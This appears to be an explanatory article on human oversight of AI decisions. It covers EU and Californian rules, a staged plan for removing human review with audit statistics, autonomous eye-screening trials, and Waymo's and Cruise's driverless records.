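Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and policing. Developers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

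Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border authorities. The article also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that the person must catch, so a company could satisfy much of it with a well-designed stop button and a trained operator, even if the operator makes the results worse.

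The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so an organisation needs to check which date applies to its system.

The United States has no general equivalent, but some states regulate particular decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field may do so.

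Under California's rule, an insurer can let an AI approve treatment by itself, but only a clinician can refuse it. That makes sense if a wrong refusal does much more harm than a wrong approval, though the rule does not stop a clinician from signing refusals without reading them.

The rules for AI that replaces a doctor's decision are mostly unfinished. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, notes that payment systems have no category for care delivered without a clinician, and that regulation and liability are based on a clinician supervising. Axios reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a discussion paper in August 2026 in which it considered assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed.

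### Removing review in stages

An organisation should not stop reviewing its AI's outputs until it can answer yes to all of these:

- On its own recent cases, does the AI alone do at least as well as the best arrangement with a person, once errors are weighted by harm?
- Does this hold for the groups of cases where a mistake would be worst?
- Can it find out the right answer for cases that nobody reviews?
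- Can it stop the system quickly and do the work another way?
- Does the law allow it, and has somebody accepted responsibility for the errors?

Review can then end one step at a time.

| Stage | What happens | What the organisation learns |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run | People decide and do not see the AI's answer | How accurate each is alone |
| Approval | The AI decides, but a person must approve | The catch and introduction rates |
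| Later check | The AI acts, and a person checks every case soon afterwards | Whether the AI's decisions hold up when nobody approves them first |
| Audit | The AI acts, and a person checks a random sample | Whether the error rate is changing |

Checking an AI's decision after it takes effect is suitable only if people can reverse a wrong decision before it does harm. This works for a payment that the company can recall, but not for an injection.

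Utah is trying to phase out physician review of AI prescription renewals in stages. In January 2026 the state announced a partnership with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for common medicines. Politico reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI issued them alone. Reviewing each class separately is sensible because an AI that handles blood-pressure drugs well may do badly with antidepressants.

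But 250 cases can reveal only common mistakes. An error that the AI makes once in 1,000 renewals has a 78% chance of not appearing among the first 250. Even if the physicians find nothing wrong, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%, so checks have to continue after the approval stage ends.

#### Audits and triggers

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a month and is normally wrong in 1% of them. An auditor who checks 1,000 of them at random should find about 10 errors. If the organisation investigates whenever the auditor finds 17 or more, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the error rate doubles, the audit has a 78% chance of detecting the change in the first month and a 95% chance of detecting it within two. An audit of 100 decisions would be nearly useless for detecting the change, since it would find about one error in a normal month and about two after the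 doubling.

The sample must be random. Complaints and appeals are worth recording, but people do not complain about errors in their favour or errors they never discover.

The organisation should act at once, without waiting for the monthly count, after events such as a single confirmed severe error, a sudden change in the kinds of cases coming in, or a rise in the share of cases where the AI's confidence is low. It should write these triggers down beforehand and name the person who can stop the system, because after a year of good results people will feel pressure to explain away a bad month.

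Bringing back human review reduces errors only if the AI's error rate has risen above the reviewer's break-even point, which was 3.8% in the earlier example. If the rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, that reviewer would make the results worse still, and it would be better to go back to the previous version of the AI or pause the affected type of case. If the rate has reached 10%, the reviewer would cut it to 6.8% while engineers look for the cause.

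#### People who can take over

Staff who will take over from the AI in an emergency need regular practice without it. A hospital could give each doctor a few unaided cases a week and score the results, which would also show whether the doctor is losing skill. The hospital should also work out how many cases its doctors could handle in a day without the AI. If the AI makes 500 decisions a day and the available staff can make 80, somebody has to decide in advance which 80 cannot wait.

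#### After each new version

A new version can be better on average and still introduce new errors. Suppose the old version was wrong in 200 of 10,000 cases, and the new one corrects 100 of those but gets 50 others wrong. The error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. If most of the 50 new errors are in doses for children, the new version may still be more dangerous.

An organisation can find such errors with fairly little effort by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases and having judges look only at those where the outputs differ. The new version should then go through the stages again, though perhaps faster. If the organisation still uses reviewers for some cases, it also has to measure again how often they catch and introduce errors.

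### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina, and regular screening can find the damage in time to prevent blindness. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which reads photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist looking at them. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The system detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others.

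If 240 of 1,000 patients have the disease, about the proportion in the trial, the AI will miss 31 of them and refer 71 healthy people to a specialist. The specialist can correct the false alarms, but nobody corrects the misses until the patients' next screening, so the developer had to show in advance that the AI would miss few cases.

Comparing an AI with perfect specialists would leave out the patients who never see a specialist. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed the exam, compared with 22% of the referral group. If disease were equally common among those who did and didn't go to the eye doctor, specialists who never missed a case would find 22% of cases, while an AI as accurate as the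 one in the adult trial would find about 87%.

The developer also accepts liability for the AI's performance and carries malpractice insurance, so the primary care doctor who orders the exam does not have to take responsibility for interpreting an image they were never trained to read.

### Taxis without a driver

Emanuel and Baker-Butler present driverless cars as a model for medicine, claiming that people driving cars with automatic safety features kill 70% more people than Waymo's cars would. But a doctor checking an AI is closer to a person supervising a self-driving car, which this comparison does not test.

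Waymo's record is strong evidence that a company can remove the human driver safely. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. The driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. Serious crashes are rare, so the 85% figure is much less precise than it looks. The researchers also had to adjust for human drivers reporting crashes less completely than Waymo does.

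Waymo removed its safety drivers gradually. It tested with them for years, opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, and later added larger cities and then motorways. Wachter, interviewed for KevinMD's *Gradually then suddenly* (2026), recommends that medicine build trust in the same gradual way to avoid a catastrophic setback.

Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, had such a setback. In October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year.
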